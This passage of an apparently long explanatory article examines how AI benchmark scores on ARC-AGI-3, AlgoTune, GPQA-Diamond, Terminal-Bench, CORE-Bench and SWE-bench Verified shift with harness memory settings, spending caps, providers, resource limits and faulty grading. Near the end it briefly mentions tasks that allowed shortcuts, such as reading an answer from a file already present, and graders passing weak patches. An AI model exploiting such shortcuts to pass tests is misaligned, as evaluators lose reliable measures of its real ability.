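| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | standard, new prompt | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | standard, new prompt | 30.16% |
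| September | GPT-6 Astra | standard, new prompt | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Opus 4.6 has the highest launch score in the April revision of the paper. But in launch week, Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* listed it third, with 0.25%, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.37% and GPT-5.4 with 0.26%. The order of models below 1% therefore deserves little trust. ARC Prize also runs each test only once, which makes small differences even less informative. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives a score for Opus 5 at only one level of reasoning effort, because the testing window was short.

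Particle.news took the early results to show that AI agents still failed at reasoning on the fly. ARC Prize drew a similar conclusion in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, after reviewing 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. It found that the most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out the rule behind it. The models also mistook games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout, and they often completed a level without learning anything they could use on the next. All three look like failures of reasoning, and the third also looks like poor memory.

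### What the harness kept between moves

The standard harness sends the model a fresh request for every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what happened to the model's earlier work. One move went like this:

1. The harness sent the model its instructions, the history so far and the current grid, written out as text.
2. The model reasoned in private.
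3. It wrote a visible reply, and the harness carried out the last action named there.
4. The harness added the reply and the resulting grid to the history but discarded the private reasoning.
5. When the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI calls this rolling truncation.

A grid has 4,096 cells, so 175,000 characters hold only 42 grids, even at one character per cell and with no notes. A model on its 100th move could therefore access less than half of the game so far, and only the reasoning it had included in its replies.

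It could get around both limits by writing notes in each reply and copying the useful ones forward before the harness deleted them. ARC Prize hinted at this in its original instructions with the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn". In June, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that the GPT and Gemini models, unlike the other models, did not write out their reasoning in their replies. They returned only an action, such as "ACTION1", so they carried nothing forward except their moves.

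The early comparison between companies was therefore confounded, because a model's score depended partly on whether it tended to think in private or in its reply. ARC Prize changed the instructions to invite notes explicitly, but it did not retest the six earlier models, presumably the four from launch plus GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, because it estimated that doing so would cost $40,000. The rise from GPT-5.5's 0.43% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% thus combines a better model with better instructions, and nobody has measured the two effects separately.

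### OpenAI changes two settings

The new instructions did not solve the problem for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's researchers looked at its attempts and found that it was dwelling on each action and making little progress. It had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again on every move.

They rebuilt the harness on the Responses API, the newer of OpenAI's two interfaces for programmers, and turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation history, and compaction summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of deleting its beginning. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first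 on the official leaderboard.

OpenAI also estimated from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48%. The new settings brought Sol within ten points of that average, but someone who had read only that humans solve 100% of the games would have thought Sol was still far behind.

OpenAI published the post five days after Opus 5 set its record. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3%, scored on the public games, with Opus 5's 30.2%, scored on the semi-private ones. In the standard harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If that proportion had held with the new settings, Sol would have scored roughly 22% on the semi-private games, behind Opus 5. This estimate is rough, and the published scores aren't enough to determine which model was ahead.

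### The Provider Adapter

In September, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in a second harness of its own, the Provider Adapter, which likewise preserves private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives semi-private scores and costs for both harnesses at every level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Cost (US dollars) | Adapter score | Cost (US dollars) | Gain in points |
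|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 26,098 | 98.6% | 17,332 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 37,317 | 98.4% | 18,147 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 40,705 | 99.9% | 18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 48,090 | 98.4% | 19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 38,166 | 98.0% | 21,298 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 49,791 | 96.7% | 23,457 | 61.5 |

The two headline scores differ in effort level as well as harness. The best standard result, 62.7%, came at max effort, and the best adapter result, 99.9%, came at high effort. At the same effort level, the adapter adds between 36 and 81 points, so there is no single harness effect, even for one model on one benchmark. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every effort level. Across the public and semi-private games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

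The best standard run cost about $475 per semi-private game, and the best adapter run cost about $342. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses. All twelve Astra runs cost more than $10,000, the maximum for a run under ARC Prize's testing policy, and neither the policy nor the Astra post explains the exception. After Opus 4.8 exceeded the limit in June, ARC Prize said that it would impose a hard maximum per game. If Sol and Opus 5 played under that maximum and Astra didn't, the difference in spending limits is another confound when comparing their scores.

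Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had made this comparison, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair one. That is still a very large improvement between two models from the same company. The claim that Astra had matched people should also be reported with the harness used. At max effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but this was in the adapter.

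### Which of the two settings mattered?

OpenAI's post credits both settings but gives no score for either alone, and ARC Prize's adapter also turns on both together. Let $s_{00}$ be Sol's score with neither setting, $s_{10}$ its score with retained reasoning only, $s_{01}$ with compaction only and $s_{11}$ with both. The gain of 25 points then has three parts:

$$25 = (s_{10} - s_{00}) + (s_{01} - s_{00}) + (s_{11} - s_{10} - s_{01} + s_{00}).$$

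The first bracket is the effect of retained reasoning alone, the second is the effect of compaction alone, and the third is the extra gain or loss from combining them. OpenAI published only $s_{00}$ and $s_{11}$, so any split of the 25 points among the three is consistent with the published scores. The third part could well be large, because retained reasoning takes up space. With rolling truncation still on, it would push older moves out of the history sooner, and a model might gain little from keeping its reasoning about moves it could no longer see.

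The comparison also changed a third setting, the limit on the history, from 175,000 characters to 175,000 tokens. OpenAI considers the two limits similar because its models use about one token per character of the grids, but nobody has reported a run that changes only this limit.

The bottom row of Astra's table comes closest to a separate test. With reasoning effort set to none, the model should have no private reasoning for the adapter to preserve, but its score rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that rise presumably came from compaction. Discarding reasoning may also have lowered scores, since in the standard harness Astra scored 35.2% with no private reasoning and only 17.5% with a little. A model without private reasoning has to reason in its reply, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize doesn't discuss this dip, and with one run per setting it could be chance. Sol may also have responded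 differently from Astra.

Which setting produced most of the gain affects whether a fair harness is possible. If it was compaction, ARC Prize could keep its common interface and add a step that summarises long histories in the same way for every model, which any tester can do. If it was retained reasoning, the harness will have to differ from company to company, because companies hide their models' private reasoning and each has its own method for passing it back. Two more runs of Sol on the public games, one with only compaction turned on and one with only retained reasoning, would do much to settle the question.

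### Claims of 100% for Claude Opus 5

Other companies report that Opus 5 can play almost perfectly in their own harnesses. NVIDIA claims 100% with its AVO agent system, compared with "a 30% model baseline", and credits the system's design. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes the same comparison for its open-source toolkit.

In both cases the baseline comes from the semi-private games and the new score from the 25 public ones. Outside teams have little choice, because ARC Prize doesn't release the other games for general academic use. *Schema* (2026), an academic paper on another such harness, uses the public games for the same reason. A better baseline is the number of public games that models had already solved. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that when ARC Prize tested Opus 5 in July, models had by then solved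 six of the 25 between them. Finishing all 25 is a big advance on that if the companies' accounts are right, but ARC Prize doesn't verify outside results by default.

The Strands harness gave Opus 5 much more than a memory, although Strands calls it minimal. The model could search a complete log of the game and write and run programs, and it wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games. The harness also follows the design of PRO-LONG, which comes from a team that helped ARC Prize test ARC-AGI-3 before launch, so it is not simply the general toolkit that Strands promotes to developers as ready for any job. ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, and in a maze game Astra built a small library of programs for navigation, combat and patrol movements. ARC Prize points out that its human testers had no such tools, or even a scratch pad.

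NVIDIA's system sent the model text grids and no images. According to news.baeke.info (2026), the system completed all 183 public levels in 6,624 actions, 12% fewer than VISTA, a rival harness using the same model. NVIDIA says the comparison is not a controlled ablation. The two harnesses differ in several ways, including how they present the grid.

A perfect score on the public games is weak evidence. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves, to make this point. Agno's *ARC-AGI Arcade* reports 100% for GPT-5.6, but Agno openly states that the agent used what it had learned in earlier runs. This removes the unfamiliarity that the test depends on.

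It has also become unclear which games are harder. The paper describes the semi-private games as significantly harder than the public ones, which fits Opus 4.8's scores of 1.5% on the semi-private games and 4.9% on the public ones. In its current policy, ARC Prize describes the public games as harder and expects higher scores on the semi-private ones, but doesn't explain the reversal. The reason matters because ARC Prize also treats a narrowing gap between the two sets as a possible sign that the semi-private games have leaked. Until it explains the change, a score on the public games is a poor guide to how the same system would score on the semi-private ones.

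### Same interface or same conditions

ARC Prize argues for giving every model the same standard harness because, if each company chose its own settings, a difference in scores might reflect the settings instead of the models. A harness made for these games would also measure its designers' ingenuity, and ARC Prize believes that a future AI with general intelligence should be able to solve the games without outside help.

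The paper also reports an experiment in which researchers built harnesses around three public games. ARC Prize then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0.0% on another game, BP35. The paper concludes that models can read the grids well enough and that harnesses don't carry over from seen games to unseen ones.

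The first conclusion is fair, at least for TR87. The second doesn't follow, because TR87 was not one of the three games used to build the harnesses. Unless the Duke team had seen it some other way, their harness worked on one new game and failed on another. The harness let the model run Python code to look things up in its own history, because the grids would otherwise have filled the model's memory. This isn't a strategy for a particular game, so there was evidence at launch that the handling of history was a limiting factor on some games.

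OpenAI argues that developers should test a model as they train and deploy it. Its models learn to work with their earlier reasoning available, as it is in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A harness that removes this reasoning tests them under conditions that customers never encounter. Using the same interface for every model can also treat models unequally, as it did when some wrote their thoughts in the reply and others kept them private. The Decoder reports a further dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Claude's already had.

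ARC Prize's own comparison with people gives OpenAI some support. ARC Prize says in its policy that it tries to give human and AI test-takers exactly the same procedure, but a person playing these games doesn't forget every thought after every move. However, OpenAI has an obvious interest in settings that suit its models, and it compared Sol in OpenAI's preferred settings with other companies' models in a generic harness.

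François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted much of OpenAI's argument. He ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that different settings create "a potential parity issue" but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes labeled results from both harnesses.

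That is sensible, because the scores measure different things. The 62.7% and 7.8% scores compare how well Astra and Sol learn unfamiliar games when each has to manage its own notes. The 99.9% score shows how well Astra plays with the memory features OpenAI sells with it. Comparing Astra with Opus 5 when both have their makers' memory features would require an adapter score for Opus 5. The outside harnesses can't supply one because they add programming tools and use other games. ARC Prize doesn't regard either of Astra's scores as proof of general intelligence, because the games are small, closed and predictable.

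### What the early scores can support

The scores below 1% showed that the models of early 2026 could hardly play these games with a bare interface and no help with memory. But the harness had removed part of what the models would have learned from, so the scores didn't show that they were unable to learn an unfamiliar game.

The harness doesn't explain every failure. Opus 5 and Astra scored 30.16% and 62.7% in the standard harness, so a good enough model could partly overcome the harness's limits by keeping notes. Some failures in the replays happened before the harness had deleted anything. In one game, Opus 4.7 had seen by its sixth move that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never combined the two into a plan. The history still contained every grid at that point, so this looks like a failure of reasoning.

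The cause of other failures is less clear. In another game, Opus 4.7 understood the mirrored movement by move 4 and discovered a new mechanic at move 227, but then started assuming rules that didn't exist. By then it had lost the record of its early moves, unless it had copied its notes forward. Opus 4.8 spent about 490 actions on one level, trying five contradictory theories. A player that couldn't remember rejecting the first theory might well do the same.

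*DiG-bench* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. Its developers rewrote five of the public games, replacing the grids with short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the semi-private set, completed every level of all five without being told the rules, so it could evidently work out hidden rules by trial. But the rewriting removed much of the spatial reasoning and, because the strings are short, most of the demand on memory. The developers also couldn't reproduce the games' logic exactly. The result doesn't show which of these changes made the difference.

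Running the early models again in both harnesses would be the direct way to find out. ARC Prize decided against retesting six of them with the new instructions because it would have cost $40,000. At list prices, three of its twelve Astra runs each cost more than that.

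## Scores set by a budget, a harness or a server

ARC Prize spent tens of thousands of dollars on single runs of GPT-6 Astra, whereas AlgoTune, a benchmark that asks models to make programs run faster, allows one dollar per task. According to Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks and collects their results, AlgoTune has 154 tasks from mathematics, physics and computing, such as compressing files and encrypting data. For each task, the model tries to make a program from a well-known library run faster while keeping its output correct. A harness called AlgoTuner lets the model repeatedly edit its code, time it and check the output, and keeps the fastest correct version.

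Some weaker models ranked above stronger ones. In 2026 Florian Brand, who works on AI evaluation at Trier University, traced this to the one-dollar spending cap and to the harness, AlgoTuner. Expensive models reached the cap within a few messages, so they had little chance to improve on a first attempt. AlgoTuner also used an outdated format for tool calls, the messages a model sends to trigger actions in the harness, and this produced useless actions.

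Brand also reran the test informally. Such reruns can help show that the cap and the format matter, but they can't replace the leaderboard. They also can't show how much each problem lowered a given model's score unless someone changes the cap and the format separately.

### How a price cap turns token price into rank

AI companies charge by the token, and in a loop like AlgoTuner's, each new message usually sends the whole conversation so far back to the model. If every message adds $k$ tokens and the model costs $p$ dollars per token, then $n$ messages cost about

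$$C(n) = pk\,(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{pk\,n(n+1)}{2}.$$

Suppose two models each have a $1 budget, and every message adds 5,000 tokens to a conversation that the model is charged to reread each time. The strong model costs $15 per million tokens and the weak one costs 50 cents. The strong model can afford four messages, since a fifth would bring the bill to $1.13, while the weak one can afford 27. Real prices are more complicated, because output costs more than input and many companies discount text the model has already read.

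Now suppose that each message from the strong model has a 20% chance of finding a program five times as fast, and each message from the weak model has a 5% chance. AlgoTune's score is the harmonic mean of the speed-ups $s_i$ over all $N$ tasks,

$$H = \frac{N}{1/s_1 + 1/s_2 + \dots + 1/s_N},$$

and a task with no improvement counts as 1 here.

| Model | Messages | Tasks sped up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
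| Strong, one-dollar cap | 4 | 59% | 1.9 |
| Weak, one-dollar cap | 27 | 75% | 2.5 |
| Strong, 27 messages whatever the cost | 27 | 99.8% | 5.0 |

The strong model is four times as likely to succeed with each message, but it still gets the lower score. Better programs wouldn't change this, because the harmonic mean is so sensitive to unimproved tasks that even infinitely fast programs on 59% of the tasks would give a score of only 2.4.

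A bad tool-call format makes this worse, because a useless message costs as much as a useful one. If half of the strong model's four messages do nothing, it speeds up 36% of the tasks instead of 59%. Halving the price would raise the score, because the same model could then afford six messages and would speed up 74% of the tasks.

### The same model from different companies

A test score can also be wrong because of the company running the model. Anyone can download and run an open model, but a tester without suitable hardware has to rent access from one of many companies, called providers. The tester might reasonably assume that the choice of provider doesn't matter.

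Epoch AI ran several open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, GLM-4.6 and two versions of Kimi K2, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate science questions. It ran each model through different providers, kept everything else the same and averaged four runs for each score. Every model's score varied between providers, some more than others.

The faults were mostly in how providers served the models, not in how well the models knew science. Some providers returned rate-limit errors, refusing requests because too many had arrived. Some returned empty answers or cut answers off before the token limit. Others applied a lower token limit than they advertised. gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for some of these questions, so Epoch AI dropped the providers whose limits were too low for it. Testers can also set gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort to low, medium or high, but when they used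 Amazon Bedrock through the intermediary OpenRouter, the setting didn't reach the model and all three levels scored the same. Anyone who had used only that route might have concluded that extra reasoning doesn't help this model.

Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then marked the question wrong. If a share $e$ of requests fail for reasons unrelated to the question, a model with true accuracy $a$ will score

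$$a_{\text{obs}} = (1 - e)\,a.$$

With $a$ at 80% and one request in ten failing, the score is 72%. Epoch AI chose this rule to compare providers, since a failed request leaves the customer without an answer. For its published model scores, it normally reruns a test until no requests fail.

Leaving failed questions out of the score would be fair for rate-limit errors, which occur at random, but it is less fair for cut-off answers, because hard questions tend to need long answers. Suppose a model gets 80% overall but only 50% on the tenth of the questions that need the most tokens, and the provider cuts off its answers to exactly those questions. Marking them wrong gives 75% and leaving them out gives 83%, so neither rule recovers the true 80%.

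New models had more trouble than established ones. Providers served GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the older Qwen3, and Epoch AI says that such bugs are common after a release and disappear over time. Unfortunately, that is also when most people want to know how good a model is. (OpenRouter, through which some of the errors arose, paid for the tests on its platform, but Epoch AI says it kept full editorial control.)

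The interface can affect a score as much as the provider can. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reports a 23-percentage-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own interface and the standard one modelled on OpenAI's. This is a developer's figure for its own product, but it is at least plausible, because preserving a model's memory between requests nearly tripled one score on ARC-AGI-3.

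### Prompt wording mattered less than the harness

Epoch AI compared four popular implementations of GPQA-Diamond and found that they use different prompts. Some tell the model to think step by step and some don't. Their default temperatures, which set how randomly the model picks its words, range from 0 to 1. gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% across different prompts and temperatures, but its scores varied by about as much when runs were repeated with the same settings.

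Epoch AI concludes that wording usually has little effect on modern reasoning models in simple tests like this one. The evidence is a little weaker than that conclusion, because a score of 77% on 198 questions has a margin of error of about six points either way. An effect of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed.

Harnesses made a much bigger difference on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs for the model to fix, some with faulty tests. Changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts on the same benchmark and found that a single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, so luck can't easily explain effects as large as 11 or 15 points.

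The harness matters more on SWE-bench Verified because it supplies the tools for finding and editing files, and a model that can't use them can't fix anything. Brand and Denain (2025) reported in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that some models were often unable to call the tools in their harness, so those attempts failed. DeepSeek's R1 scored 33% in their tests, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different harness. Brand later diagnosed the same kind of fault in AlgoTune, but because he co-wrote the earlier report, the two findings don't independently confirm each other.

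In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered his predictions in advance and ran five models on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. He ran them in three harnesses: a simple loop of reasoning and acting, a planner followed by an executor, and a team of agents that plan, act and rate the result. Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder questions varied by up to 28 points between harnesses. On those questions, the team of agents beat the simple loop with Claude models but not with Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5. Giving every model the same harness can therefore favour one company's models, as on ARC-AGI-3.

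### Memory limits on Terminal-Bench

The computer an agent works on can change its score, even when the model and harness stay the same. Terminal-Bench gives agents command-line tasks, such as compiling a large program or training a small model. Each attempt runs in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own allocation of processor and memory. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an allocation for each task.

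Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors. Anthropic had used the recommended memory as both the guaranteed minimum and the hard limit, so its system killed any container that exceeded that amount, even for an instant. The official leaderboard ran on a service that tolerated short spikes in memory use.

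Anthropic then ran one Claude model in the same harness under six settings, from strict enforcement (1x) to no limit:

| Resources | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| 3x | 2.1% | no clear difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Up to about 3x, the extra resources prevented crashes but hardly raised the score. Most of the attempts that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway, because the agent wasn't on its way to a solution when it ran out of memory. The 5.8% error rate therefore lowered Anthropic's score by less than 5.8 points.

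Above 3x, errors fell by another 1.6 points while successes rose by almost 4, so more than 2 points must have come from something other than prevented crashes. Anthropic attributes this to agents being able to use approaches that need a lot of memory. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of standard Python packages. Under tight limits, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and succeed under tight or generous limits.

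In the same test on 227 SWE-bench problems, providing up to five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points, as expected for tasks that need less memory. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below three points on such leaderboards unless the testers have documented and matched their settings. Its staff also noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, but they didn't measure this.

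### Time limits on the same benchmark

Anthropic mentions time limits without testing them. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a paper about Terminal-Bench, reports that more than half of failed attempts ran out of time. The share was 18% in Google's Gemini CLI harness and 68% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. As with memory, many of those attempts might have failed anyway, so the researchers allowed up to 32 times the original limit. Few attempts then timed out, except those by small models, and most of the remaining failures were on tasks that the agents couldn't solve under any setting tested.

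On Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the standard time limit, OpenAI's models scored much higher in the company's own harness, Codex, than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's plainer harness. Most of that gap closed when the limit was 32 times as long. Codex had mainly made the models faster, so most of the gap under the standard limit reflected speed rather than ability to solve the tasks.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) finds that removing the memory and time limits raised scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 5 to 10 points. Most of the gain came from a handful of tasks, and the paper names five, including getting the game Doom to run on an unusual processor. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so five that went from never solved to always solved would add 5.6 points. A gain of that size therefore doesn't mean the models had become generally better at working in a terminal.

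Slow infrastructure can also lower a score without producing an error message, because it uses up part of the time limit. The agent has less time to work if the provider responds slowly, or if a tester runs several attempts at once and they compete for bandwidth while downloading software.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since changed the limits. Snorkel AI reports that version 2.1 fixed 28 of the 89 tasks, some of them because the limits were too tight for valid solutions to finish. For version 4.0, the maintainers used Anthropic's method, running the tasks with far more resources than they should need and then choosing settings that don't affect the score. Every task now has an eight-hour limit.

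### Separating the harness from the grading on CORE-Bench

Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, which tests the ability to reproduce published research, rose from 42% to 95% because of a new harness and corrected grading. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, whose group runs the benchmark, reports the intermediate score in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, posted in December 2025.

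1. In CORE-Agent, the group's own harness, Opus 4.5 solved 19 of 45 tasks (42%).
2. In a harness built on Claude Code, submitted by Nicholas Carlini, it solved 35 of 45 (78%) under the same automatic grading.
3. After the group corrected the grading by hand and removed one impossible task, it had solved 42 of 44 (95%).

The new harness added 36 points, and the corrections added about 18. Eight tasks had grading problems. The group had run each task three times and accepted any answer within a range calculated from the results. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, that range had zero width, so the grader rejected answers with tiny rounding differences. Other tasks had instructions that could reasonably be read in more than one way. The removed task needed a dataset that was no longer online.

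This split depends on the order of the changes. Kapoor gives no corrected score for the CORE-Agent run, so his account doesn't show what better grading alone would have added. It may have been less than 18 points. He explains that many of the errors were found only once an agent was good enough to reach the right answer by a route the group hadn't expected. The best agents scored around 20% when the benchmark was new, and at that level a bug in grading a hard task doesn't affect the score.

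Claude Code was also not better for every model, as the scores on the leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, show:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.1 ranks first in one column and last in the other. Each figure is from a single run on 45 tasks, so the smaller differences may be luck. Kapoor doesn't know why Opus 4.5 gained so much. He suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

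The group later found more faults. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 tasks with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file that was already there. The 95% score could therefore have been too high, as well as the 42% score too low. The group corrected or removed these tasks and added ten new ones, which made 39 in total. The best agent scored 100% on the new version, so the claim that the benchmark is solved still held.

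The size of the harness effect changed when the tasks were corrected. Opus 4.5 scored 82% in CORE-Agent and 90% in Claude Code on the corrected version, reducing the gap from 36 points to 8. The comparison is loose, because the tasks had changed and Opus 4.5 used its thinking mode only in Claude Code, but it suggests that the faulty tasks had exaggerated the difference between the harnesses. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the gap was large even on the corrected tasks, with scores of 51% in CORE-Agent and 95% in Codex. Opus 4.6 scored 100% in CORE-Agent.

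Nadgir and colleagues read the logs to see how GPT-5.4 had behaved differently in each harness. In CORE-Agent, it took its answer from a chart image in 56% of runs, compared with 1% in Codex, where it usually used the program's text output. When models in any of the harnesses turned to a chart as a last resort, they got about half of the answers wrong. In one task, CORE-Agent had left links to a folder that didn't exist, so the input data seemed to be missing. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results and submitted the wrong one, while Opus 4.6 noticed the bad links, replaced them and got the answer. The harness was clearly at fault, but GPT-5.4 was partly to blame for not fixing the links, since researchers' files are often messy too.

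### When a cap is a fair part of the test

Every test needs a limit, and sometimes the limit is part of what the test is meant to measure. *TML-Bench* (2026) gives agents 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds to build a model from a table of data, because producing something decent quickly and improving it step by step are different abilities. If an agent does well only with 1,200 seconds, its low score at 240 seconds is still a fair measure of what it can do in that time. Readers can see both scores and use the one that matches their own deadline.

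Money can also be what a test measures. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, proposes an "expenditure horizon" for problems like making a program faster, defined as the budget at which an agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement. AlgoTune's ranking would likewise be useful to somebody with a dollar to spend on each program. But most people would read a table of speed-ups as showing which model writes the fastest code, and the ranking is a poor guide to that.

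A limit is also fairer if the model can plan for it. On Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the harness shows the model after every turn how many tokens it has left. The allowance is two million new tokens plus twenty million that the model has already read, and Epoch AI has seen models reach it only in odd cases, such as when they get stuck in a loop. A cap like that controls costs while affecting few results. Epoch AI raised its token limits in February 2026 and scores improved significantly, but it upgraded the harness and the containers in the same update, so the effect of the higher limits alone is unknown.

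In the corrected CORE-Bench, Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, repaired a crashing program and computed the right result, but a 45-minute limit expired before the harness collected the answer. The benchmark tests whether an agent can reproduce a paper's results, and Opus had done so. Kapoor's group had originally chosen papers whose code runs in under 45 minutes, so if the code takes nearly that long, the limit leaves very little time for installing and repairing anything.

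Removing every limit also favors some agents over others. Anthropic's results show that agents that use little memory do better under tight limits, while generous limits help those that install a lot of software. Anthropic suggests a ceiling high enough to prevent accidental crashes but low enough that any change in score stays within the noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, that ceiling was about three times the designers' original estimates. This keeps the task as its designers intended, but it assumes that their estimates were sensible, and version 2.1 had to loosen some of them.

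Even with eight hours per task, Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time or output tokens on Terminal-Bench 4.0. It used 21.6 billion tokens over the whole benchmark, while Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. A setting that allows longer outputs might have helped, but the maintainers hadn't turned it on. A company paying by the token has good reason to count those failures against Sonnet 5, but the score is only a lower bound on how many of the tasks it could solve without those limits.

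## Coding tests that reject correct programs and leak their answers

Eight of CORE-Bench's 45 tasks had grading problems. SWE-bench Verified, a far more widely quoted coding test, had faults in about the same share of its problems. Their effect on the scores is harder to work out because the grader rejects some working programs, but leading models had seen some of the answers in training, which can help them pass problems they would otherwise fail.

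### How hidden tests mark a patch

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 bugs from twelve open-source Python projects. Each bug was reported in a public message called an issue, and the project's programmers later fixed it. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, a set of changes that fixes the bug. It does not receive the programmers' fix, called the gold patch, or the tests that decide whether its own patch is accepted.

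Those tests come in two sets. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The other passes on the old code and should still pass after the patch, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. If any test fails after the patch, the model gets no credit.

The tests in the first set came with the human repairs. The programmers wrote them to check their own code and had no reason to allow for a different solution. Each project's maintainers had approved every repair, which Brand and Denain found reassuring. That approval shows that the repairs were good, but not that the tests would accept other good repairs.

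The first version of SWE-bench, from 2023, had many such faults. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of its problems, with three people judging each one, and kept the 500 that became SWE-bench Verified.

### What engineers found in 138 problems

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. To find out whether the models or the benchmark was responsible, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

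In about 49 of these, the tests are too narrow because they require a particular way of writing the solution. One issue is a request to make the pylint project's diagram tool read type hints, the notes in a program that state what kind of data a variable holds. The human repair included a new function named `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the issue, but the hidden tests import the function by name. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error before the tests check what the patch does.

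In another 26 or so problems, the tests are too wide, because they check for work that the issue doesn't ask for. For example, a repair to the mathematics project sympy fixed three faults in one function, but SWE-bench Verified describes only one of them to the model. Models often fixed that fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven problems had other kinds of flaws.

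The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 didn't consistently solve, and problems with unfair tests are likely to be among them. It is weak evidence about the other 362 problems. Since o3 consistently passed those, their tests can't be rejecting every patch, but they might be accepting incorrect ones. Because the audit started from failures, it would mostly find faults that lower scores.

Some evidence suggests that coding tests also accept incorrect programs. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed patches that the grader had passed, and would have rejected many of them. Maintainers also reject working code over style, so some of the rejected patches did fix their issues.

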